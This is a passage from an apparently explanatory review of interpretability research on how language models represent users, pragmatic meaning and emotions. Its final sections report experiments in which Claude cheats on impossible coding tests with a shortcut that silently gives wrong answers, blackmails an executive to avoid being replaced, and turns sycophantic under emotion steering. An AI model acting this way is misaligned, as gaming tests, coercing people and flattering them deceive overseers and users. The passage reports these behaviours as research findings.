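Another approach is to keep the words fixed and change the situation, as with Tom and the library. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) does this with 300 everyday questions. "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a father says it to a daughter who is playing video games. When a panicked student says it to classmates, it suggests the student hasn't done the homework. The wrong options are mostly meanings the same question would have in other situations, so a model can't find the right answer from the question alone.

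On 400 hard items with five options each, 12 models scored between 45% and 67%, while people averaged 88%. The models scored far above the 20% expected from guessing, so they must be using the situation. They often erred by reading too much into a remark. When an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?", people hear an offer of help, but one model interpreted it as "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." The researchers chose the hard items partly because models and people disagreed on them, so the gap overstates the models' general weakness.

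### Does pragmatic inference share machinery with theory of mind?

If models understand Tom's reply by working out what he wants to convey, the parts of a model that handle beliefs and desires should also help with implicature. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) call this functional integration in *On Emergent Social World Models*. The alternative, functional specialisation, is that models use separate mechanisms for implicature and for reasoning about beliefs and desires.

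They first gave 48 open models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatic ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores therefore account for a little under half of the variation in pragmatic scores (0.68² ≈ 0.46).

This correlation could arise because better models are better at everything. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore measured general language ability with two other tests, one on grammar and the other on whether one sentence follows from another. They then predicted each model's pragmatic score from its size, whether it was fine-tuned, and either its theory-of-mind score or its language score. The predictions were clearly better with the theory-of-mind score.

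This control is useful but leaves room for other explanations. It shows that theory of mind predicts pragmatic scores better than grammar and sentence inference do, but it doesn't hold language ability constant. Most of the theory-of-mind and pragmatic questions also require following a short story, so being good at that could improve both scores. Some of the theory-of-mind sets also cover non-literal communication, which would raise the correlation.

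The second part of the study borrows a method from brain research. Neuroscientists find areas that respond to thoughts about other minds by comparing brain activity during stories about false beliefs with activity during similar stories about things like an outdated photograph. Tsvilodub and colleagues had GPT-5 write new stories of both types. In one, Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out running. In a matching control, a printed bus schedule is out of date. Other sets covered economic games, moral responsibility and whether a remark is literal, ironic or deceitful.

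In each of 20 models, the researchers recorded the output of every layer just before the model had to answer. They looked for units (single numbers in these outputs) whose values differed reliably between stories about minds and control stories. They selected at most 1% of all units, set them to zero and repeated the tests. For comparison, they also zeroed the same number of units from those that responded least to the difference between the stories.

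Zeroing the mental-state units lowered pragmatic performance by 0.30 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.39) and theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35). These are regression coefficients. If they are on the usual log-odds scale, a drop of 0.30 would take a model from 60% accuracy to about 53%.

Most of that drop was not specific to the mental-state units, though. Zeroing them caused a drop only 0.07 larger for pragmatics (0.02 to 0.12) and 0.06 larger for theory of mind (0.02 to 0.11) than zeroing the unresponsive units. In the same example, zeroing the unresponsive units would reduce accuracy to about 54%, and zeroing the mental-state units instead would lower it by less than two more points. The difference is small but probably real, since both intervals exclude zero. Zeroing units can also push a model into states it never normally reaches, which may be why zeroing even the unresponsive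 ones had such a large effect.

Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, and several of their other results justify the caution. They had predicted that zeroing the mental-state units would hurt pragmatics more than general language ability. The estimated difference was in the predicted direction, at 0.17, but its interval included zero (−0.07 to 0.41). The overall effect also came mainly from the units they found with stories about beliefs and economic games. Zeroing the units they found with stories about irony and deceit, which are closest to pragmatics, did no more damage than zeroing the unresponsive ones. The researchers find this puzzling. One possible reason is that the model had to label a remark in these stories as literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless, so the method may have picked out units that process the labels.

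Zeroing the mental-state units also hurt performance on Kim and Schuster's box test about as much as on the social tasks. The shared components may therefore mostly keep track of a situation, which would fit Sahin's finding that the same attention heads handle people's mistaken beliefs and outdated photographs. A reader needs to keep track of the situation to understand Tom's reply, but that isn't the same as reasoning about why he gave it.

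### What a model represents about its user

In a chat, the user is the speaker whose meaning matters most. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for an internal model of the user in LLaMa2Chat-13B, a post-trained chatbot. They trained linear probes on invented conversations in which a language model played users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes. They added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or the equivalent for another attribute), and the probes then identified the right category from the activations 94% to 98% of the time.

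They then steered the chatbot along similar directions while it answered questions such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 compared the answers for opposite kinds of user and matched each to the right user in at least 93% of cases. Some effects were harmful. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot originally offered direct and connecting flights, but when the researchers set the user's class to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

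Attributes such as age may be easier to detect in role-played users than in real ones, because a model playing a teenager is likely to exaggerate. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. Probes trained on messages that state or strongly hint at an attribute scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations.

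Holmov and colleagues avoided the problem by asking three post-trained models about the user in each of about 58,000 texts. The questions covered 13 attributes, including whether the user was looking for the truth. Slightly under half of the texts were real conversations with a chatbot, and the rest were adversarial prompts. The researchers trained a small component to compress a model's activations at the end of each text into 128 numbers. They added this information to a copy of the model that hadn't seen the text, and the copy had to give the same answers about the user.

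In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with these numbers changed the model's answer about a chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random direction. The same steering also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time, so the model's representations of a user's attributes overlap. Changing the inferred intent also affected which requests the model refused.

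Unlike age and class, which are stable facts about a person, an implicature depends on what the person wants at that moment. Kwon (2026) studied this more directly in *They Infer What You Meant*. Someone tells the model that they have finished a birdhouse, and only an earlier sentence indicates whether they want admiration or criticism. The final sentence is identical in both cases, and Kwon recorded the activations just before the model's reply.

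In all six post-trained models, a probe trained on seven ways of expressing each wish identified the wish perfectly in an eighth. A classifier that only counted words performed at chance. The probe was 99% accurate in the base versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, so this representation comes from pretraining. Counting words is a rather weak control, because it can't connect "flaws" with "mistakes", and a model can make that connection without inferring what the writer wants.

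These base-model results also come from messages in which the writer more or less stated the wish ("Be blunt"), so they require little pragmatic inference. In a harder version, the maker says the object is a birthday present for their mother or is going into a portfolio. Probes on the six post-trained models could tell which response the maker probably wanted 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for counting words. To check whether the probes were just detecting warmth, Kwon trained them on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones. They were right only 63% to 83% of the time, which is still better than chance. It is still unknown whether base models represent a wish that the writer only implies.

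The models' replies didn't always reflect what the models represented. Qwen2.5 3B offered unwanted feedback to about a third of the people who wanted only recognition, and two of the other five models did much the same. Steering Qwen2.5 3B raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 98%, and none of 48 random directions had as large an effect. But in both Qwen models that Kwon steered this way, steering also suppressed most of the feedback people had explicitly requested, so it did more than match replies to what users wanted. In another test, probes could distinguish fairly well between people who wanted sympathy and people who wanted solutions, but steering worked no better than random directions.

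Telling Qwen2.5 3B that the user wanted recognition worked nearly as well as steering, with 93% of replies suitable. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the share of suitable replies to 45%, apparently because it encouraged the model to offer help.

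## How do models represent emotions, and whose emotions are they?

Someone who shows a friend a birdhouse hoping for admiration will probably be hurt if the friend lists its faults. To predict what that person says next, a model has to infer how they feel now from what they wanted. It also has to keep that hurt separate from the feelings of the friend, who may think the advice was kind.

The first representation of this sort that researchers found in a predictor was much cruder. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network solely to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, yet one of its neurons came to track whether a review was favourable. A review usually has one writer with a verdict on one product, so there is little doubt whose feelings these are. The network was also recurrent, so it could use the verdict later only by keeping it in its single running state.

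A transformer can store information at the point in the text where it first comes up and retrieve it later. In 2023 Tigges and colleagues found that transformers represent sentiment along a single direction, and that changing the activations along it changes the text they generate. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports that some of this information sits at tokens with no emotional content, such as punctuation marks and names. A comma after a complaint can therefore carry the complaint's tone. But a direction that runs from good to bad can't distinguish anger from fear, or one person's anger from another's.

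### Making an emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for finer distinctions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write short stories in which a character felt one of these emotions. They used 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence, with 12 stories for each combination of topic and emotion, or 205,200 in total. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so an angry character sets down a mug hard enough to shatter it, and a nervous one keeps wiping his palms on his jeans.

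The researchers then recorded the residual stream as the model processed each story. They averaged it from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If mₑ is the average over all the stories for emotion e, and m is the average over all emotions, the emotion vector is

vₑ = mₑ − m.

Subtracting m removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction about somebody in an awkward situation. The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the topics should largely cancel out too. Finally, the researchers found the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues and removed those directions from the vectors. To measure an emotion at any token, they calculated how strongly the activations at that token point along that emotion's vector.

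The researchers checked the vectors on a large collection of other documents, and each vector activated most strongly on passages that illustrate its emotion. They also calculated which next tokens each vector makes more likely. These include "grief", "tears" and "lonely" for the "sad" vector, and "urgent" and "bankrupt" for the "desperate" vector.

The stories limit what the vectors can capture, because Claude wrote them on request and they show emotion through rather stereotyped signs, such as shattered mugs and sweaty palms. A vector made from these stories may respond less well to someone like Tom, who shows his annoyance by saying something nice.

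### The Tylenol test

A vector made from such stories might respond only to words that often accompany an emotion. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote nearly identical prompts in which a number changes how alarming the situation is. In one, a user says they feel great because they have taken some Tylenol and all their pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening.

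The two prompts differ in one digit of the dose. At that digit, the early layers show no clear difference in emotion. In later layers, the reading for "terrified" is higher with the larger dose, and the gap is widest just before the Assistant's reply.

A program that matched emotional words would treat the prompts alike, presumably detecting happiness in both. To detect the danger, Claude has to combine the number with the drug. It could do this with a learned association, since texts that mention enormous doses of painkillers are often about overdoses. But that association would link a situation to a feeling, and anyone's concept of terror includes many such links.

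The user in this example is delighted, but Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the reading for "terrified" as the model's assessment of the situation. So an emotion vector doesn't simply reflect how the user feels, even when it is measured on the user's own words.

Two other experiments show the same progression from words to meaning. In the first, a user says they are *not* feeling some emotion. The early layers respond to the emotion word much as they would without the "not", but by the late layers the reading for that emotion has dropped almost to zero. In the second, a user's marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, and the user then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The early layers respond to the two descriptions in nearly the same way, but in the late layers the reading for "happy" stays higher throughout the description if the marriage has been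 good.

### Pleasant, unpleasant, calm and intense

Comparing Claude's 171 emotion vectors shows which emotions the model represents similarly. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. The first direction accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, a dimension psychologists call valence. The second accounts for about 14% and runs from serene or reflective states to playful or angry ones. It roughly matches what psychologists call arousal, the intensity of an emotion.

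Sofroniew and colleagues compared these positions with human ratings from a 1977 study, which were available for 45 of the emotions. The correlation was 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal, so the positions account for about 66% of the variation in the valence ratings and 44% in the arousal ratings. They don't find this especially surprising, and say that a simple word-embedding model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might produce similar results.

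Hollowell tested this. He had Claude write 205,200 new stories to the same design and used them to extract emotion vectors from Gemma 2 27B, an open base model. He then repeated the procedure with Gemma's input embeddings, the fixed vectors it assigns to tokens before any layer runs. These contain no information about context or word order.

| Source of the emotion vectors | Correlation with human ratings: valence | Arousal |
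|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, two-thirds of the way through | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, two-thirds of the way through | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B, input embeddings only | 0.48 | 0.18 |

The caution was largely justified for valence, because much of that dimension is already present in the embeddings. So are many of the similarities between individual emotions. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.96 before the first layer and 0.99 later, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Arousal, by contrast, mostly comes from computation in the layers.

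The arousal result is also fragile. In Gemma, the second direction matches arousal reliably only from the late-middle layers onwards, and only when the analysis includes all 171 emotions. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. He suggests this is why Sun and colleagues, who also used 27 emotions, found no single direction for arousal in three other models.

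A good fit to human ratings is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) warns against treating such geometry as evidence of human-like emotional understanding, and notes that the human classification used for comparison reflects one particular labelling scheme. If a model's vectors for "annoyed" and "angry" lie close together, they capture something about those two words, but the model may still be unable to identify which person in a story is annoyed.

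Some of the 171 vectors respond to nearly the same text, so they don't represent 171 emotions that a model can tell apart in practice. Hollowell ran Gemma on about 47,000 ordinary documents and found the 20 passages that most strongly activated each vector. The vectors for "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages. Sixteen vectors related to fear shared so many passages that he describes them as working like a single detector of racing hearts.

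### Remembering who feels what

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 texts in which two people have different emotions and a later statement mentions both again, roughly like "Maria is calm, but Tom is furious. She hands him his coat." At the second mention of a person (here, "him"), the reading for that person's emotion is low in the early layers and rises in the later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stays low.

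The model evidently connects each emotion with a person and retrieves it when that person comes up, much as models retrieve Bob's coffee. We don't know whether the mechanism is the same, because in this experiment the activations were only read, not patched. The texts also state each person's emotion outright, so the model has to remember who feels what but doesn't have to infer it.

For 36 of Hollowell's 171 vectors, the strongest response in 25 million tokens of natural text fell on a digit inside a name placeholder in anonymised chat logs. All 36 emotions, which include gratitude, humiliation and outrage, concern how one person relates or appears to another. This may mean that Gemma gathers social emotions at people's names, as Tigges and colleagues found for sentiment. But Hollowell warns that the responses may instead be due to the placeholders being unusual. Slightly more than half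 of all the vectors had their strongest response on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word, and random directions did so even more often. The vectors identify emotional passages fairly reliably, but the single strongest token is a poor guide to where the emotion is.

### The speaker and the listener

Conversation is harder because two people's emotions are relevant at once. If Maria apologises to an annoyed Tom, a model predicting her words needs to take account of her guilt and his annoyance without confusing them.

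Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each. An excited person might be talking to a melancholy assistant, for example. From the activations on these dialogues, they computed four vectors for every emotion. Those for fear would be:

| | While the person speaks | While the AI speaks |
|---|---|---|
| The person is afraid | Present speaker's fear | Other speaker's fear |
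| The AI is afraid | Other speaker's fear | Present speaker's fear |

The two vectors for the present speaker's fear point in nearly the same direction, even though one concerns a human and the other an AI. The two for the other speaker's fear are also close to each other. But the present speaker's vectors are almost at right angles to the other speaker's, so activations can point strongly along one without pointing along the other. A model can therefore represent Maria's guilt and Tom's annoyance separately at the same token. When Tom replies, he becomes the present speaker and Maria the other, so his annoyance now belongs on the present speaker's direction.

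The model seems to have one set of emotion representations for whoever is speaking and another for whoever is listening. Both sets are arranged in much the same way, with fear close to anxiety and far from joy.

The researchers then replaced the labels for the human and the AI with "Person 1" and "Person 2" and got very similar vectors. They found no set of emotion vectors reserved for the Assistant. The model uses the same directions to represent the emotions of a chatbot, its user and two characters in a novel, as one would expect if it first learned them from stories and dialogues about people. The vectors from the original stories are closer to those for the present speaker.

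One complication is that the other speaker's vectors seem to include something about how the present speaker might react. Part of what looks like a representation of Tom's annoyance while Maria is speaking may therefore actually represent her wish to placate him. Another is that an emotion is usually directed at someone or something. Tom could be annoyed with Maria for moving the keys or with himself for being late, and a single vector for annoyance is the same in both cases. Hollowell notes that Sofroniew and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that information about the target may lie in a combination of several directions, or in what the model stores for attention to use later.

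### The moment before a reply

In a chat, the model has to move from the user's emotion to the tone of its own answer. Sofroniew and colleagues examined this with eight user messages that call for a reply in a different tone from the user's. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency on a coworker's advice. In another, the user has had sharp chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing to worry about.

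The researchers took emotion readings at the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. They then had the model write 20 tokens and averaged the readings across them. The readings in the reply correlated more strongly with those at the colon (0.87) than with those at the end of the user's message (0.59). The reading for "loving" rose considerably at the colon for all eight messages, whatever the user felt.

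So by the time the model reaches the colon, it has largely switched from the user's feelings to the tone it is about to adopt. This agrees with the finding by Dong and colleagues that probes can predict several properties of an answer before a model starts to write it. But eight messages are very few, and the 0.87 may partly reflect a habit. If the Assistant is warm in nearly every reply, then "loving" will be high at the colon and in the reply regardless of what the user said, and this alone will raise the correlation. (The researchers also steered the model with emotion vectors, which is a better test of whether they affect what it does.)

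### The search for a lasting mood

All these readings are local, in that they reflect the emotion most relevant to the words the model is processing or about to write. But people's moods usually last longer than the sentence that expresses them. If Tom is annoyed about the keys, he is probably still annoyed while he tells Maria what's for dinner.

Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked for a probe that could read a character's emotion at any point in that character's lines, whether or not it mattered at that moment. They generated dialogues that begin by describing how a character feels, then vary how much of it shows. A probe trained on all of these together had to choose between 15 emotions, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. Its accuracy on dialogues left out of training was:

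| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. It did nearly six times as well as guessing even on a neutral topic, which is perhaps the purest test of a lasting mood, and from that result alone they could easily have reported that Claude represents characters' lasting moods. But when they ran the probe on a large collection of natural documents, its readings were very low everywhere, and the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content.

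They also found a representation of what they call deflected emotion, as when someone stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry. This may be relevant to Tom's "oh, lovely", but it represents what a character is holding back at that moment, so it doesn't represent a lasting mood either.

Claude can nevertheless write characters who stay annoyed for pages. Attention could make this possible without a constant signal. At every token, an attention head computes a key, which later tokens use to find that token, and a value, which holds the information they retrieve from it. The model keeps the keys and values for the whole text. Suppose Tom's annoyance is clear from "oh, lovely", and he and Maria then discuss dinner for ten lines. The reading for "annoyed" may fall to zero in those lines. When Maria asks whether he is all right, attention heads can retrieve the annoyance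 from the earlier line and make it available for his answer.

In the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues traced for beliefs, the key serves as the address and the value as the payload. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that an Assistant whose mood seems steady throughout a conversation may likewise be retrieving similar emotions repeatedly. This fits what happens when a text mentions a person for the second time, but it remains a hypothesis. A lasting state could also exist in a form that a linear probe can't read.

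### Emotions over the course of a story

Researchers can also follow emotion over time by asking a model about it. In *The Shape of Stories Inside Neural Networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire has a model read simple stories one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the model rates how much happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise the story has contained so far, and the researchers record the activations at the sentence's last token.

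The ratings rise and fall with the plot, and the activations move across a curved surface as the story goes on. Fitting a surface to the ratings gives a two-dimensional arrangement of the six emotions that closely resembles people's judgements of valence and arousal.

This shows that a model's representation of the emotions in a story changes as events unfold. But each rating covers the whole story, so it combines every character's feelings. When Mufasa dies in *The Lion King*, Simba is heartbroken and Scar, who killed him, is triumphant. A high sadness rating would fit the scene without showing whether the model represents Simba, rather than Scar, as sad. The ratings also don't establish that the model has a lasting mood of the kind Sofroniew and colleagues were looking for, because it may work out each rating afresh by attending to the sentences it has already read.

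### What open models have in common

Other models share Claude's broad arrangement of emotions. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) studied versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral. They used neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, with roughly the same content, to find the main directions along which a model's activations vary with emotion. They then examined eight collections of human-written text, including Reddit comments, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

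For every model, the average direction for an emotion in these texts was close to the direction from the rewritten sentences, with average cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.94. Results were similar in English and other languages. Recognising the emotion in a single text was much harder, and linear probes restricted to the directions from the rewritten sentences averaged between 39% and 47% accuracy. Averaging over many texts removes what is peculiar to each, so the directions can agree closely even though the emotion in a single text is hard to recognise.

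Reichman and colleagues also looked at single neurons and found that information about emotion is spread over many of them, across all the layers. The sentiment neuron found in 2017 seems to have been unusual in holding so much information about sentiment by itself.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3, they collected the features that respond to words associated with each of 26 emotions, separately for English and Chinese. When they arranged the emotions using these features, the arrangement correlated with people's ratings of valence and arousal in both languages. However, they tested single words such as "joyful", and their method of arranging the emotions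 used the emotion labels. Their result therefore shows that models have learned the emotional associations of words in two languages, but does not show that models can infer an emotion from a situation.

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) asked Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to name the emotion in real people's Reddit comments. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to distinguish the two using the model's activations. They counted two emotions as close together if the classifier often confused them. Maps based on these distances matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

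The maps are roughly V-shaped, with neutral comments at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. Many psychologists now draw emotions this way, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense. The V shape means that the relation between emotions isn't perfectly linear, though Choi and Weber find that straight directions are a good approximation. However, the maps use only the comments that the models labelled correctly, about 19% of the total for Gemma and 14% for Mistral, and the structure could be much less clear for the rest.

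The results in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) seem to conflict with those of the other studies. Jeong extracted vectors for 20 emotions from several small open models, and the vectors for opposite emotions never pointed in opposite directions. The lowest cosine similarity between "happy" and "sad" was 0.32, whereas in Claude the similarity between the vectors for joy and sadness is negative. Jeong concludes that small models organise emotions differently.

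But Jeong subtracted the average for neutral texts, and Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all emotions. A simple example with two coordinates shows how much this matters. The first coordinate is how pleasant a text is, and the second is how emotional it is. Neutral texts are at (0, 0), happy ones at (1, 3), sad ones at (−1, 3), and the average over all emotions is at (0, 3).

- Subtracting the neutral texts leaves happy at (1, 3) and sad at (−1, 3). Their cosine similarity is (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8, because both texts are emotional.
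- Subtracting the average over emotions leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a cosine similarity of −1.

The same activations can therefore yield either result. The second method also guarantees some negative similarities, since vectors measured from their own average add up to zero and can't all point the same way. The Claude result is still informative because joy and sadness are among the negative pairs. Jeong's measurements don't establish that small models lack this structure.

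Jeong's other findings are easier to interpret. He compared depths in one model, SmolLM2 1.7B, where emotions were most distinct halfway through the layers and nearly indistinguishable a quarter of the way through and at the end. In all seven models where he could compare writing with reading, emotions were more distinct when he took the vectors from stories the model was writing than from passages it was reading.

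### Why someone feels that way

Emotions differ largely in how people judge what has happened. Psychologists call these judgements appraisals. If something bad happens and you blame yourself, you may feel guilty. If you blame somebody else, you are more likely to be angry, and if you think nobody is to blame, you may just be sad.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, looked in ten instruction-tuned models for appraisals, which are judgments about a situation, such as how pleasant it is and who is responsible for it. They used 6,800 descriptions of events. The writer of each had named the emotion they felt and rated the situation on 23 appraisal scales. Each model had to give the emotion as its next token, and the researchers kept only the cases where it agreed with the writer, at least 2,700 per model.

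In every model, probes could identify the emotion about as well from the middle layers as from any later layer. The researchers then copied activations at the last token from one description to another with a different emotion. Copying the output of the attention heads changed the model's answer only in a narrow range of middle layers, for example layers 9 to 11 of the 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. Copying the output of the MLPs had its effect in slightly later layers. In that model, attention also first focused on the emotionally important words in the description at layer 9. Attention seems to collect the emotional clues in these layers, and the MLPs then process them.

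To test whether appraisals influence which emotion Llama 3.2 1B names, Tak and colleagues trained a linear probe for each appraisal. An event that is someone else's fault also tends to be unpleasant, so the probes' directions overlap. The researchers therefore kept only the part of each direction that the others don't share, and steered the model along it. At layer 9, the effects were mostly what psychologists would predict. Strengthening the judgement that somebody else was responsible made "anger" a more common answer, and weakening it made "guilt" more common. Strengthening the judgement that the situation was pleasant made "joy" and "pride" more common. The same changes had effects that made little psychological sense in earlier layers, and no effect in late layers.

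This result is more interesting than another map of valence and arousal because it concerns the reasons for an emotion. But it doesn't quite show that the model judges who was responsible and then infers anger. Tak and colleagues removed the overlap among the appraisals, but not the overlap between appraisals and emotions. In the middle layers, the direction for "someone else did it" already points partly towards anger, so steering the model along it may have produced anger directly. The researchers accept that appraisals and emotions might only be correlated inside the model, and they tested this on only one small model.

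Responsibility also connects Tom's annoyance to Maria, because she moved the keys. To capture that connection, a model would need to represent which person was responsible, but the appraisal that Tak and colleagues changed distinguishes only between the writer and somebody else.

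## Do emotion representations affect behaviour, and do they come from pretraining?

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors affect its behaviour or only help it describe feelings, such as when it writes an angry character. They steered the model with these vectors while it chose between activities, wrote code and answered users. They also took readings from its base model to see how much was already there before post-training.

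### Choosing between activities

The researchers wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked Claude which it would prefer in every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They compared the scores Claude gave to "A" and "B" as the next token, and used the results to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone was rated 2465, formatting data into tables was rated 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings was rated 583.

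They then asked how Claude would feel about each activity and took emotion readings on the words describing it. Readings for "blissful" correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and readings for "hostile" at −0.74. These correlations alone don't show that the vectors affect the choice. Claude's developers train it to refuse to help with fraud, and a description of fraud might activate "hostile" anyway, so a high "hostile" reading and a low Elo score could occur together without either influencing the other.

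The researchers therefore added an emotion vector to the activations at the words describing half of the activities, left the other half unchanged, and asked for Claude's preferences again. "Blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, it would now choose the altered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, a vector's effect on the scores closely tracked how its readings had originally correlated with them (r = 0.85).

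The added vectors were large, at half the average length of the residual stream vector. Vectors of this size can damage a model, but damage wouldn't raise some scores and lower others in the order that the readings predicted. It is harder to rule out that the vectors changed how Claude interpreted the activities. If the "hostile" vector is added to the words describing a table-formatting task, Claude may read the task as something done out of spite and turn it down for that reason. The emotion vector would still affect the choice, but by changing what the option seems to involve rather than by acting like a mood.

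### Cheating on impossible tests

In another experiment, Claude had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. One task was to add up 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than Python's built-in function. The numbers in the tests happened to be evenly spaced, and a quick formula gives the sum of such a list. Claude could cheat by checking that the first ten numbers were evenly spaced and then applying the formula to the whole list. This passes the tests but gives a wrong answer, without warning, for a list that breaks the pattern later.

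In one transcript, the reading for "desperate" rose as Claude's attempts failed and fell after the cheat worked. Steering showed that the vector can also affect whether Claude cheats. Over seven tasks of this kind, Claude cheated about 5% of the time when researchers steered away from "desperate" at a strength of 0.1, and about 70% when they steered towards it at the same strength. Both figures come from steered models, so the gap between them overstates the change from Claude's normal behaviour. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect, with cheating falling from about 65% to about 10%.

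The next table gives results at half that strength for the adding-up task and for a test of blackmail.

| Steering | Cheats on the adding-up task | Blackmails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 100% | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 100% | 66% |

When the researchers steered away from "calm", Claude's reasoning became agitated ("WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."). But when they steered towards "desperate", it sometimes cheated while its reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so someone reading only the text would have seen no sign of the vector's influence. This makes it unlikely that the "desperate" vector merely controls the tone of the writing.

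This steering was a tenth as strong as the steering used for preferences, or a fifth at its strongest, so the steered states are more likely to resemble ones that Claude reaches by itself. But the vector comes from stories about desperate characters, who presumably break rules more often than calm ones do, so steering with it could encourage rule-breaking directly rather than through the emotion.

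### Blackmail and sycophancy

In the blackmail test, Claude plays a company's email assistant. It learns that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognises too readily that the scenario is a test. The percentages in the table therefore don't show how often the released model would blackmail anyone.

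Other emotions had less obvious effects. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but strong steering made Claude tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect can't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant.

Steering Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic (more likely to tell people what they want to hear), while steering it away from them made it harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Claude normally disagreed politely, but it encouraged the belief when steered towards "loving".

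### The base model

Sofroniew and colleagues gave the same prompts to the base and post-trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see what was already present before post-training. Some prompts were neutral and others were emotionally challenging, such as a statement that the model was basically perfect and a question about how it felt that Anthropic might stop offering it to users. They measured activity along the same emotion vectors in both versions, just before the reply.

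The base and post-trained models' readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. Post-training raised the readings for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy", and lowered those for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The shifts were similar for both kinds of prompt (r = 0.90), so post-training seems to have made Claude more subdued in general. The replies changed too. When told it was perfect, the base model said it was flattered, while the post-trained model said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

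This comparison assumes that the vectors mean the same thing in both versions. The researchers acknowledge this and take the correlations as some support for the assumption. But post-training starts from the base model's weights, so the two versions probably have similar activations overall. Their readings might therefore agree along many directions, including ones unrelated to emotion. If post-training had rotated the direction for "gloomy", the base model might seem less gloomy simply because the vector fitted it less well.

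Steering the base model avoids part of this problem. Hollowell notes that Sofroniew and colleagues also did this, reporting in an appendix that the emotion vectors shifted the base model's preferences. Vectors that had lost their meaning would be unlikely to shift preferences consistently. The base model's preferences largely matched the post-trained model's, except that post-training made harmful and unsafe activities less attractive.

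These results are also hard to attribute to human writing alone. When asked about being withdrawn from service, the base model described itself as an AI assistant that Anthropic had created to be helpful, harmless and honest. Its pretraining text therefore probably included material about AI assistants, and perhaps conversations with earlier versions of Claude. The readings can still come from next-token prediction, but some of that text may have reflected the post-training of other models.

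### Evidence from open models

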